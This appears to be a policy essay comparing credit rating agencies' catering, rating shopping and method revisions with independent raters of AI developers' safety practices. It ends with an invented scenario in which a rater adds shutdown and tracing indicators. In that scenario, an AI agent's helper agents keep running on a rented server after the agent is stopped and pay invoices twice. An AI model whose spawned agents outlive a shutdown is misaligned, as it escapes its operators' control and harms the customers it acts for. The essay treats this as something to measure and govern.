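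The rating agencies reached agreement by adjusting their models' results. Griffin and Tang had found that S&P's upward adjustments grew between 2004 and 2007 and were larger when its model allowed only a small AAA slice. Sensible reasons for adjusting, such as a skilled CDO manager, did not explain this pattern. The later study found that the competitor's assumptions partly explained the adjustments. When Moody's assumptions allowed an AAA slice 10 percent larger than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its result upward by about 7 percent. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted its result upward by about 3.5 percent.

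The agencies did not discuss their results with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other had said. Eric Kolchinsky, who led a CDO team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

CDOs that received larger upward adjustments tended to be downgraded more. If the agencies had been adjusting for facts their models left out, these CDOs should have done better than the models predicted. When S&P had judged a CDO's assets riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded that CDO further than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have returned to their original opinions once the deals were sold. This is good evidence of catering, though Griffin and colleagues caution that their regressions only approximate how the agencies responded to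 each other.

Catering also appears in ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn found that as competition from Fitch increased, ratings from Moody's and S&P became higher and less precise. They found no support for shopping, but Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found some near the bottom of investment grade, where an extra favorable rating is worth most. The two practices often go together, because a rater has a reason to cater only if the issuer can go elsewhere.

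### How S&P lost a market and returned to it

Researchers can rarely observe a rater suddenly losing its customers and then changing its method. S&P went through both between 2011 and 2012 in its ratings of commercial mortgage-backed securities, which pool loans on offices, shops, hotels and apartment buildings. The case concerns "conduit/fusion" deals, which usually combine a few large loans with many small ones.

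S&P's model counted a loan as defaulting during its term if the property's income didn't cover the yearly payments and the property was worth less than the loan. To be cautious, S&P assumed high payments, such as at least 8.25 percent of the loan for an office building, even if the borrower paid less. In December 2010, the group that rated new deals began using the average of the assumed and actual payment rates.

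Suppose a $100 million office loan costs the borrower $6.25 million a year and the building brings in $7.5 million. S&P's old method would put the yearly payments at $8.25 million, more than the building brings in, while its new method would put them at $7.25 million, which the building can cover. The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2018) found that on seven of eight deals, the change reduced the cushion of lower slices protecting each rating by 25 to 55 percent. S&P didn't tell investors about the change.

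In July 2011 S&P gave a preliminary AAA rating to bonds with a cushion of 14.5 percent, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015). S&P's published standard for a typical pool was 19 percent. Investors asked why the cushion was so small, and S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings on that deal and another. One deal then failed to close, and issuers stopped hiring S&P for conduit/fusion deals for more than a year.

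S&P tried to return with a new method in 2012. It announced a target cushion of 20 percent and published an article suggesting that commercial mortgage losses would average about 20 percent in conditions like those of the Great Depression. The senior employee behind the study had first calculated losses above 50 percent and then settled on about 29.5 percent. With a 20 percent cushion, losses of 29.5 percent on a $100 million pool would cost AAA investors $9.5 million of their $80 million.

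After talking with the ratings group, he excluded defaulted mortgages that had taken more than three years to resolve, which removed many of the worst losses. The data also included mortgages from as early as 1900, many of which the Depression had not affected. He told a confidant that the article had become a "sales pitch". In a later self-evaluation, he wrote of balancing "the best theoretical solution and the best business solution".

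The advertised cushion rose from 19 to 20 percent under the new method, which made it look slightly stricter. But when S&P had tested the method on eight deals within the range it called typical, the average cushion was 18.8 percent and the lowest was 14.8, close to the one that investors had questioned in 2011. Six of the eight deals were also less diversified than S&P's description required, and they would have needed even smaller cushions if they had been diversified enough. If S&P had published these results, investors could have seen that the advertised 20 percent was misleading.

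S&P rated about 25 deals under the new method by June 2014. In *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, Baghai and Becker (2016) compared its ratings with Moody's and Fitch's ratings of the same securities. After the shutout, S&P's ratings were 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than its competitors'. The difference was larger for big deals and frequent issuers, which probably brought in more revenue. There was no such difference for other kinds of commercial mortgage securities, where S&P had kept its business. A later version of the study, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), reported that the number of deals S&P was hired to rate partly recovered.

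The pattern fits catering, but the evidence is stronger for 2012 than for 2010. In a second *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015), the SEC's enforcement staff alleged that the head of the ratings group had loosened the calculation in 2010 to attract business. They cited an email in which she said S&P had lost a deal because it was more conservative than other agencies. In the SEC's *Initial Decision* (2017), the judge found no evidence of a commercial purpose and concluded that she had believed the change was justified, but that she was negligent in not making sure S&P disclosed it. The SEC sent the case back because of a Supreme Court ruling on the SEC's judges, and she settled in 2018 over negligence alone, with a $7,500 penalty.

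Baghai and Becker's results are consistent with the judge's view of 2010. They found that S&P was not more generous than its competitors before the shutout, even though it had already loosened its calculation. S&P may have been stricter than its competitors before it loosened the calculation, so that the change only brought it level with them.

S&P settled the SEC's charges for more than $58 million and paid another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts, according to the SEC (2015). It also agreed to stop rating conduit/fusion deals for a year. It agreed to retract the Depression article without admitting or denying the findings about it.

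Investors had questioned a rating that looked too generous, as those who trust reputation to keep raters honest would hope. But issuers chose the rater, so S&P could win back work by being generous to them, and the investors' complaint led to a less accurate method.

### What AI developers can choose

AI developers already choose who examines their models. A developer could ask a strict evaluator for a private assessment and, if the result was bad, hire a more lenient one and publish only the second report. Outsiders may never learn that it dropped the first evaluator. Bolton and colleagues report that Farhi, Lerner and Tirole found that sellers may try the toughest certifier first if they can hide a failure. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. The answers would be more useful if companies also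 listed every evaluator they had engaged, including those whose results they didn't publish.

Developers can also quote the most favorable public rating. Raters measure different things, so many companies have one worth quoting:

| Company | Result it could quote | Result it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lowest cheating rate of 20 models, from Gray Swan | 35 out of 100 for transparency, from Stanford |
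| Meta | One point ahead of Google DeepMind, from SaferAI | D+ against Google DeepMind's C, from the Future of Life Institute |
| Google | C, third of nine, from the Future of Life Institute | 62.8 percent cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Gray Swan |

A single rater can also give a developer many scores to choose from. If a model were equally good on all 17 of Gray Swan's benchmarks and each score had an independent error of typically 10 points, its best score would be about 18 points too high on average. Raters can limit selective quoting by displaying an overall result prominently and asking companies to quote it alongside any partial result.

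A developer can also decline to answer a rater's questions. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey for summer 2026, and they received the four lowest scores. Companies with good practices have more to gain from describing them, so this doesn't show that failing to respond lowered the scores.

A company can even score higher by not answering the survey. Answering is one of the ten information sharing indicators, so going from an A to an F on it lowers the overall score by about 0.07 points if indicators within a domain count equally. Sixteen of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four governance indicators. If honest answers would lower a company by one letter on two of those three, it would lose 0.08 points, slightly more than by not answering.

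Reviewers could remove this advantage by treating an unanswered question as a bad answer. Companies with mediocre policies would then do better to describe them, and the companies that stayed silent would mostly have bad ones. The rule would be unfair to a company with a good legal reason not to answer, so the rater should let companies explain a refusal.

### Ratings nobody asked for

A developer can't suppress an unsolicited rating. Mistral did not return the survey, but the institute still gave the company an F and published it. An issuer shopping for credit ratings could have declined to buy a rating that low. An unsolicited rater can also adopt a stricter method without losing a fee.

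An outside rater can't easily look inside a company. The Future of Life Institute chose its indicators partly according to what companies disclose. It doesn't assess how much they invest in protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because they rarely publish this. This is a serious omission, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. An embedded evaluator might learn about this investment, but only on terms the developer had accepted.

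Unsolicited raters can partly make up for this by using evaluators' reports as evidence. They should give less credit for a report if the developer chose the evaluator, saw the result first and could have withheld it. They could also give more credit for a published report if the developer announced the evaluation before it began, since people could then at least notice if a report was missing.

### Whether competition raises standards

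Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to keep their standards current. The history of credit ratings partly supports this, but the effect of competition depends on the kind of competitor. Flynn and Ghent, in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, studied new agencies that began rating structured finance when the older agencies had very poor reputations. The table compares their result with three others, each summarized by Baghai and Becker or by Griffin and colleagues.

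| Competitor | Market | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch | Corporate bonds | Ratings from Moody's and S&P became higher and less precise |
| New agencies after the crisis | Structured finance | They rated higher than the older agencies, which then seem to have become more generous |
| Egan-Jones | Corporate bonds | S&P's ratings improved, especially for companies that are hard to assess |
| A challenger to a monopoly | Insurance companies | Ratings improved |

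Egan-Jones charged investors, so it had less reason to please issuers. S&P had to worry that investors would notice if Egan-Jones spotted trouble first. Fitch, by contrast, relied on issuers for its fees. Who paid the rater may explain the first and third results, although the studies also differ in other ways.

The insurance case fits this pattern less well. Baghai and Becker suggest that the difference may come from who uses the ratings, since insurance ratings are mainly for consumers, or from how many raters the market had at the start. A second rater can expose a monopolist's mistakes, while a third may mostly give issuers another chance to shop for a favorable rating. Under a monopoly, though, customers who need a rating can't go elsewhere when quality falls.

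Competition among verifiers that developers hire would probably slow revisions rather than speed them up, as its supporters expect, because the verifiers would compete much as Fitch did with Moody's and S&P. Competition among unsolicited raters is more promising, because a rater that finds a new failure can embarrass one whose method missed it, and the developer can't get rid of either rater.

These raters can also cater to an audience, in their case readers and donors. A harsh grade makes better news than a mild one, so a rater competing for attention may become stricter without good evidence. Raters that publish their evidence, as SaferAI does, make this easier to detect.

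## Carrying out a revision under written rules

After the financial crisis, regulators in the United States and the European Union wrote rules for how credit rating agencies change their methods. Many of these rules would have prohibited what S&P and Moody's did before 2008. The rules don't apply to AI safety raters, but a rater could adopt most of them.

### What the rules require

SEC Rule 17g-8, adopted in August 2014, requires each credit rating agency to have policies for approving, applying and disclosing changes to its rating methods (Code of Federal Regulations, *Policies, procedures, and internal controls*, 2020). The agency's board must approve every method, including its models and data. The agency must apply a material change consistently to all the ratings it affects, old and new. It must promptly publish the change, the reason for it and the likelihood that existing ratings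 will change. It must also post a notice of any significant error that could change current ratings, and state which version of the method it used for each rating.

Other safeguards in the US rule are weaker. An agency must consider having independent staff review a new method, inviting public comments and testing its models against past results, but it doesn't have to do any of them. The only fixed deadline applies to ratings influenced by a conflict of interest. If the agency hasn't revised or confirmed such a rating within 15 days of discovering the conflict, it must put the rating on watch and explain why.

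The EU is stricter. Under the consolidated text of Regulation 1060/2009 (European Union, 2024), a credit rating agency planning a material change must publish the proposal, explain its reasons and implications, and take comments for a month. Article 14 also requires it to notify the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies. Once the method changes, Article 8 requires the agency to disclose at once which ratings are likely to be affected. It must place those ratings under observation and review them within six months, half the time someone at S&P proposed in 2007. The six-month deadline dates from the original 2009 regulation, and legislators added the comment period in 2013.

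The regulators didn't write each rule for one particular case, but many of the rules match a failure at S&P or Moody's:

| Failure | US rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| S&P kept old mortgage ratings when it adopted a stricter model | Apply changes consistently to current and future ratings | Review affected ratings within six months and re-rate where needed |
| Moody's hid its CPDO coding error | Post a notice of significant errors | Tell ESMA and the rated companies immediately, and publish errors that affect ratings |
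| Moody's tried out its bank method on published ratings | Consider inviting comments first | Take comments for a month |
| S&P loosened its commercial mortgage calculation without telling investors | Publish the change and name the version used | Publish the new method and its starting date |
| S&P left a mortgage model in use for a year after finding problems | Consider regular independent reviews | Review every method at least once a year |
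| Moody's rated CPDOs although it had never rated anything like them | Consider whether rating an unusual product is feasible | Validate methods against historical experience |

In Britain, which has its own version of the EU regulation, the FCA's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) reminded agencies that they must report errors to the regulator even when no rating changes.

Neither the SEC nor ESMA may tell an agency what its methods should contain. An agency could follow every step in the rules and still adopt a bad method. The rules would have helped more with the problems that S&P and Moody's knew about and didn't fix than with the fall in house prices, which almost nobody expected.

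The EU's rules can also slow a needed change. Article 8 has no stated exception for emergencies, and agencies may change ratings only in accordance with their published methods. Suppose analysts discover on March 1 that a method badly understates a risk, and publish a proposed fix on March 15. The agency can't use the fix until mid-April and may take until mid-October to finish reviewing old ratings. For at least six weeks, it knows that some ratings are probably wrong but can't use the better method to lower them. That delay is still short compared with the year S&P took to adjust its mortgage model.

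The process for errors is faster because the agency must correct them immediately, and the paragraph on errors doesn't mention a comment period. An agency therefore has a reason to classify an outdated assumption as an error when it is in a hurry, and an error as an outdated assumption when it wants more time.

### How well agencies follow the rules

The SEC's staff inspect every registered agency each year. A staff report from the SEC (2025), covering the 2024 inspections, describes problems at eight of the ten agencies. Several problems concerned methods directly:

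- One of the three large agencies had no policy requiring it to post notices of all significant errors, ten years after the SEC adopted the rule.
- The board of a medium-sized agency approved a method but not a quantitative tool that appeared to have a significant effect on its ratings.
- Another medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to one company for about five years, although several committees had reviewed the rating.
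- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings, and a committee then met at short notice to do so. The agency denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings.

These are the staff's conclusions, and the Commission hasn't ruled on them. Inspectors had found similar problems before the rule existed. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one large agency and five smaller ones hadn't followed their own methods. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reported that procedures had improved but that some agencies still weren't following their own criteria. Inspectors look at a different sample of ratings each year, so one can't tell from the counts whether compliance has improved.

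Bradshaw (2020), then a law student, argues in *Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability* that the SEC's oversight neither deters misconduct nor enforces the rules. The staff reports don't name the agencies at fault, which weakens the deterrent. But the agency with the five-year error found the error itself and reported it to the SEC, and the staff judged that agencies had dealt with most earlier recommendations. One small agency still hadn't fixed a problem the staff raised in 2022.

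SEC Commissioner Michael Piwowar voted against the requirements for internal controls and called them too prescriptive, according to Treasury & Risk's *Credit raters face new SEC rules* (2014). The inspections give him some support, since staff criticized one agency partly for listing items on its disclosure forms in the wrong order. The missing policy on errors is much more serious, because Moody's hid its CPDO error for over a year.

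ESMA can impose fines and names the agencies it punishes. In 2020 it fined Scope Ratings, a German agency, €640,000 over its ratings of covered bonds, which a bank promises to repay and also backs with a pool of loans. Scope's published method required a thorough analysis of every pool, but ESMA (2020) found that Scope had issued 559 of 622 ratings without this analysis. In 2016 Scope had also changed the conditions for requiring the analysis without notifying ESMA or inviting comments, and €90,000 of the fine was for that failure.

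Scope consulted on its 2015 method by holding conference calls and publishing a summary of the comments, according to a document from its appeal on the website of the EBA, the EU's banking regulator. ESMA (2021) reported that the appeal failed in January 2021, more than five years after Scope issued the ratings. An outsider could have read the method in 2015 and reasonably assumed that Scope was following it.

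ESMA has also fined Moody's €1.24 million over 19 ratings issued between 2011 and 2013 under a method that Moody's hadn't publicly disclosed, according to WatersTechnology's *ESMA Fines Moody's €1.24M for Credit Ratings Breaches*. In July 2026 it fined Moody's German company another €2.145 million for inaccurate and incomplete reporting (ESMA, 2026). According to ESMA's *Public Notice* (2026), the published ratings were unaffected, but the company had submitted unreliable data on its past performance and rating changes for an extended period. People outside the agency need those data to check whether its methods work.

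These cases don't show whether the rules made ratings more accurate. Most of them concern procedure, and the SEC's staff don't assess the quality of methods. ESMA comes closer to checking accuracy, because it must verify that agencies test their methods against past results and take account of what they find.

### What AI raters disclose

AI raters already do some of this voluntarily. AI45Lab, which evaluates the risks of advanced models, publicly lists each release of its framework. Its entry for one update mentions newer models and benchmarks, but readers also need to know how the update would affect the scores of models already tested. Stanford's researchers explained many of their 2025 changes indicator by indicator, which is more useful than a short log entry.

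Even small corrections need a record. The first version of SaferAI's paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) gave Anthropic the top score, 35 percent, and put the score companies could reach by adopting the best existing practices at 52 percent. A later version gives 34 and 51 percent. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare them, but someone who has read only one and then sees the other's score cited could mistake the difference for a change at Anthropic.

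CI Ratings, a credit agency, has a standing page on its website for errors that affect its ratings, and it keeps each notice there for at least 12 months. An AI rater should have a similar page but keep the notices permanently, because people continue to cite old editions. The page should include errors like the mismatch between OpenAI's C and C+ in the summer 2026 index.

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to having a revision calendar, because it calls its index biannual. But that schedule doesn't tell developers whether the method will change in the next edition. Since 2013, EU law has required credit rating agencies to publish a calendar each December for their ratings of governments and to explain any departure from it. An AI rater could likewise announce which edition will include the next planned revision, and reserve the right to make an urgent one sooner. Examples of public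 consultation before a revision are harder to find.

AI laws so far impose such duties on developers, not on raters. California's SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify what developers disclose (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*), and New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. METR (2025) has written a model safety framework for developers that includes triggers for reassessing it and a log of changes. A developer that followed it would document its revisions more carefully than the law requires of its raters. If legislators license IVOs, they could require error notices, version labels and rescoring deadlines as conditions of the license.

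Most AI raters are small, but these rules are not especially expensive to follow. The EU allows ESMA to exempt agencies with fewer than 50 employees from some requirements on governance and staff rotation, but not from the rules on changing methods. An AI rater should add an emergency exception, which the EU's comment period lacks. It could adopt an urgent change at once, take comments afterward, and let the change expire after three months unless the rater confirms it.

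### A new kind of incident

Suppose a nonprofit rater scores nine developers every January and July. Version 3 of its method takes the unweighted average of 18 indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. The minimum score is 80 for an A, 65 for a B, 50 for a C and 35 for a D. The developers and all the numbers are invented.

In early March, a business stops an AI agent made by Cedar, one of the nine developers. Four helper agents that it had started on a rented server keep running for two days and pay several invoices twice. On March 20, a customer of Fir, another developer, has the same problem. The rater's written policy requires the rater to consider a revision when a second developer has the same kind of incident and no indicator covers it, and none of the 18 indicators covers this one.

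Reviewers regrade three developers from scratch using the new evidence, and their grades differ from the published scores by an average of 6 points. The rater estimates an 80 percent chance that the gap is real. Two editions would appear before the next planned revision, so the expected total error from waiting is 0.8 × 6 × 2 = 9.6 points. The rater has already estimated that a break in the series would do as much harm as an error of 5 points, so it decides to revise.

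If this step failed, outsiders would see two similar incidents in the news and nothing about them on the rater's website. The rater should publish the date it learned of each incident, so people can tell how long it took to act.

### Warning readers before the scores change

A rater can warn readers much sooner than it can responsibly change a score. On March 27 this notice appears beside all nine existing grades:

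> Version 3 does not test whether stopping an agent also stops the agents it started, so scores may be too high. A decision on a new test is due by May 29.

The warning does not change the grades because nobody has yet measured the problem. It covers every developer because the same flaw could affect the other seven. Moody's Watchlist is similar, but it names companies under review, whereas this warning concerns the method. EU law does not require agencies to place ratings under observation until after a method changes, which is later than readers would want.

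A warning is useful only if it's specific. Readers would learn nothing from a permanent statement that the rater continually reviews its methods, because it would always apply. Readers would also start to ignore warnings if there were too many, so each one needs a date by which the rater will act on it or withdraw it. If the rater decides that the gap isn't serious, it should give its reasons when it withdraws the warning.

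Outsiders can check whether the warning about the grades appears in the downloadable data as well as on the website. If it appears only in a blog post, anyone who copies the grades into a spreadsheet will miss it. If the warning is still there a year later and the rater hasn't decided whether to revise the method, the rater is probably using the warning as a substitute for a revision.

### Drafting and testing two indicators

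On April 3 the rater publishes two draft indicators and invites comments for a month. The first, shutdown, is the percentage of test runs in which stopping an agent also stops all its helpers within a minute. The second, tracing, is the percentage of helpers that the customer can find in a log. If all 20 indicators had equal weight, each would count for 5 percent of the total. The reviewers' fresh grades suggest that this is too little for the new ones, so the rater gives each of them 10 percent and leaves 80 percent for the 18 old ones.

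A business that uses AI agents points out that the draft shutdown test covers only helpers on the developer's own computers, but Cedar's ran on a rented server, so the rater widens the test. Oak, a developer, asks for a year's delay. The rater refuses, publishes the request and explains its decision.

An unexplained difference between the draft and final indicator should make an outsider suspicious, particularly if it helps one developer. Another bad sign would be a test that all nine developers could pass by adding a paragraph to a policy.

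Next, the rater tries the indicators on past incidents. Testers who don't know which developers had incidents run the releases in use at the time of the incidents, along with comparable releases from the other developers. Meanwhile, other staff search old reports and find a similar case at Oak from the previous fall that the people who drafted the indicators hadn't known about.

Cedar, Fir and Oak receive the three lowest marks for shutdown. The chance of this would be 1 in 84 if the marks had nothing to do with the incidents, but that figure exaggerates the evidence because the staff designed the test with the Cedar and Fir incidents in mind. Oak is a fairer check. It has the lowest mark of the seven developers other than Cedar and Fir, which would happen by chance one time in seven. The trial therefore gives the indicator only modest support.

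Birch has the next-lowest mark, although nobody has reported an incident there. The low mark could be a false alarm, or Birch could have been lucky. The rater should publish this result with the others. If it lists only the incidents its test would have caught, outsiders can't tell how many the test would have missed or how often it would have raised a false alarm.

### Approving the method and scoring the developers

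On May 29 a panel of two outside researchers and the rater's head of research approves version 4. None of them raises money or negotiates with donors, and the fundraising staff don't learn the results before the public does. The panel approves the definitions, weights, test programs and grading sheet together, to avoid repeating the credit agency board's mistake of leaving out an influential tool. It votes before anyone has calculated an overall score under the new method.

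The rater publishes each panel member's name, vote and reasons. If it published only that "the board" had approved the change, outsiders couldn't check whether a fundraiser had voted. It should also publish the grading sheet's date, because a sheet edited after the vote is not the one the panel approved.

The rater then uses parallel scoring on evidence collected up to June 1. Cedar, for example, scores 56 under version 3 and receives 10 for shutdown and 0 for tracing, so its version 4 score is 0.8 × 56 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 45.8. These are the draft results, rounded to whole points:

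| Developer | January (version 3) | July (version 3) | Shutdown and tracing marks | July (version 4) | July grade, version 3 to version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 74 | 75 | 90, 80 | 77 | B to B |
| Birch | 70 | 69 | 30, 40 | 62 | B to C |
| Elm | 61 | 63 | 60, 50 | 61 | C to C |
| Cedar | 57 | 56 | 10, 0 | 46 | C to D |
| Fir | 54 | 52 | 20, 20 | 46 | C to D |
| Hazel | 46 | 47 | 50, 10 | 44 | D to D |
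| Juniper | 44 | 44 | 40, 40 | 43 | D to D |
| Maple | 38 | 41 | 70, 50 | 45 | D to D |
| Oak | 22 | 20 | 0, 10 | 17 | F to F |

Birch, Cedar and Fir each drop one letter grade. The revision caused all three drops, because every developer would have kept its January grade under version 3. Maple gains 7 points, 3 of them from changes in its conduct. Several developers have changed their logs since January, so the rater can't recover January marks for tracing. The rater therefore uses July evidence for every developer in the comparison and discloses this.

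If the rater published only the January grades and the version 4 grades, readers would assume that Birch had become less careful since winter. Missing marks would be another sign that the revision had failed. If only the developers with reported incidents had marks for shutdown, the rater would have penalized them for a flaw it hadn't looked for in the others.

### Hearing an appeal and publishing

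On June 15 the rater sends all nine developers their draft scores and gives them two weeks to respond. None of them sees its scores earlier, whereas Moody's reportedly discussed its downgrades with banks beforehand in 2007. Cedar appeals on three grounds, and two reviewers who didn't score Cedar consider them.

Cedar's first complaint is that the testers overlooked a log it had introduced in May. The reviewers find the log, which shows 30 percent of helpers, and raise Cedar's tracing mark from 0 to 30, bringing its overall score to 49, still a D. They then check whether the testers made the same mistake with the other eight developers and find that they also missed a log at Hazel, which hadn't complained. Hazel's score rises from 44 to 46.

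Cedar also says it fixed the shutdown problem on June 10. The reviewers don't change the score because the fix came after the cutoff, but they add a dated note beside it and will test the fix for the January edition. Finally, Cedar objects that changing the standard is unfair because it designed its agents to meet version 3. Fitch defended its old ratings in much the same way, but Cedar's customers need to know whether they can stop its agents now.

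The reviewers' decision is public, along with as much of Cedar's appeal as Cedar allows. Without this record, outsiders who saw a D in a draft leaked to the press and a C in the final table couldn't tell whether the rater had corrected a fact or done Cedar a favor. Outsiders can also check which developers benefit from corrections over several editions. If only developers that appeal ever gain points, the rater probably isn't checking the others.

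On July 15 the rater publishes all nine scores at once, replaces the interim warning and leaves the January edition online with its version label. Its change log reads:

> Version 4, dated July 15, adds tests for shutdown and tracing after incidents at two developers. The changes lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points, and three grades are lower than under version 3. The January scores were not recalculated.

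Under version 3, the average was 51.8 in January and 51.9 in July, compared with 49.5 under version 4. A press release saying that AI developers had become less safe since January would therefore be wrong, as the rater's own table shows.

The revision took just under four months from the second incident. It moved the nine scores up or down by an average of 3.7 points, less than the 6 points the reviewers had expected after regrading three developers. Using 3.7 in the rater's original calculation gives an expected loss from waiting of 5.9 points, only slightly more than the 5 points for breaking the series. The rater was right to revise, but by a much smaller margin than it thought in March, and next time it should ask reviewers to regrade more than three developers before deciding.
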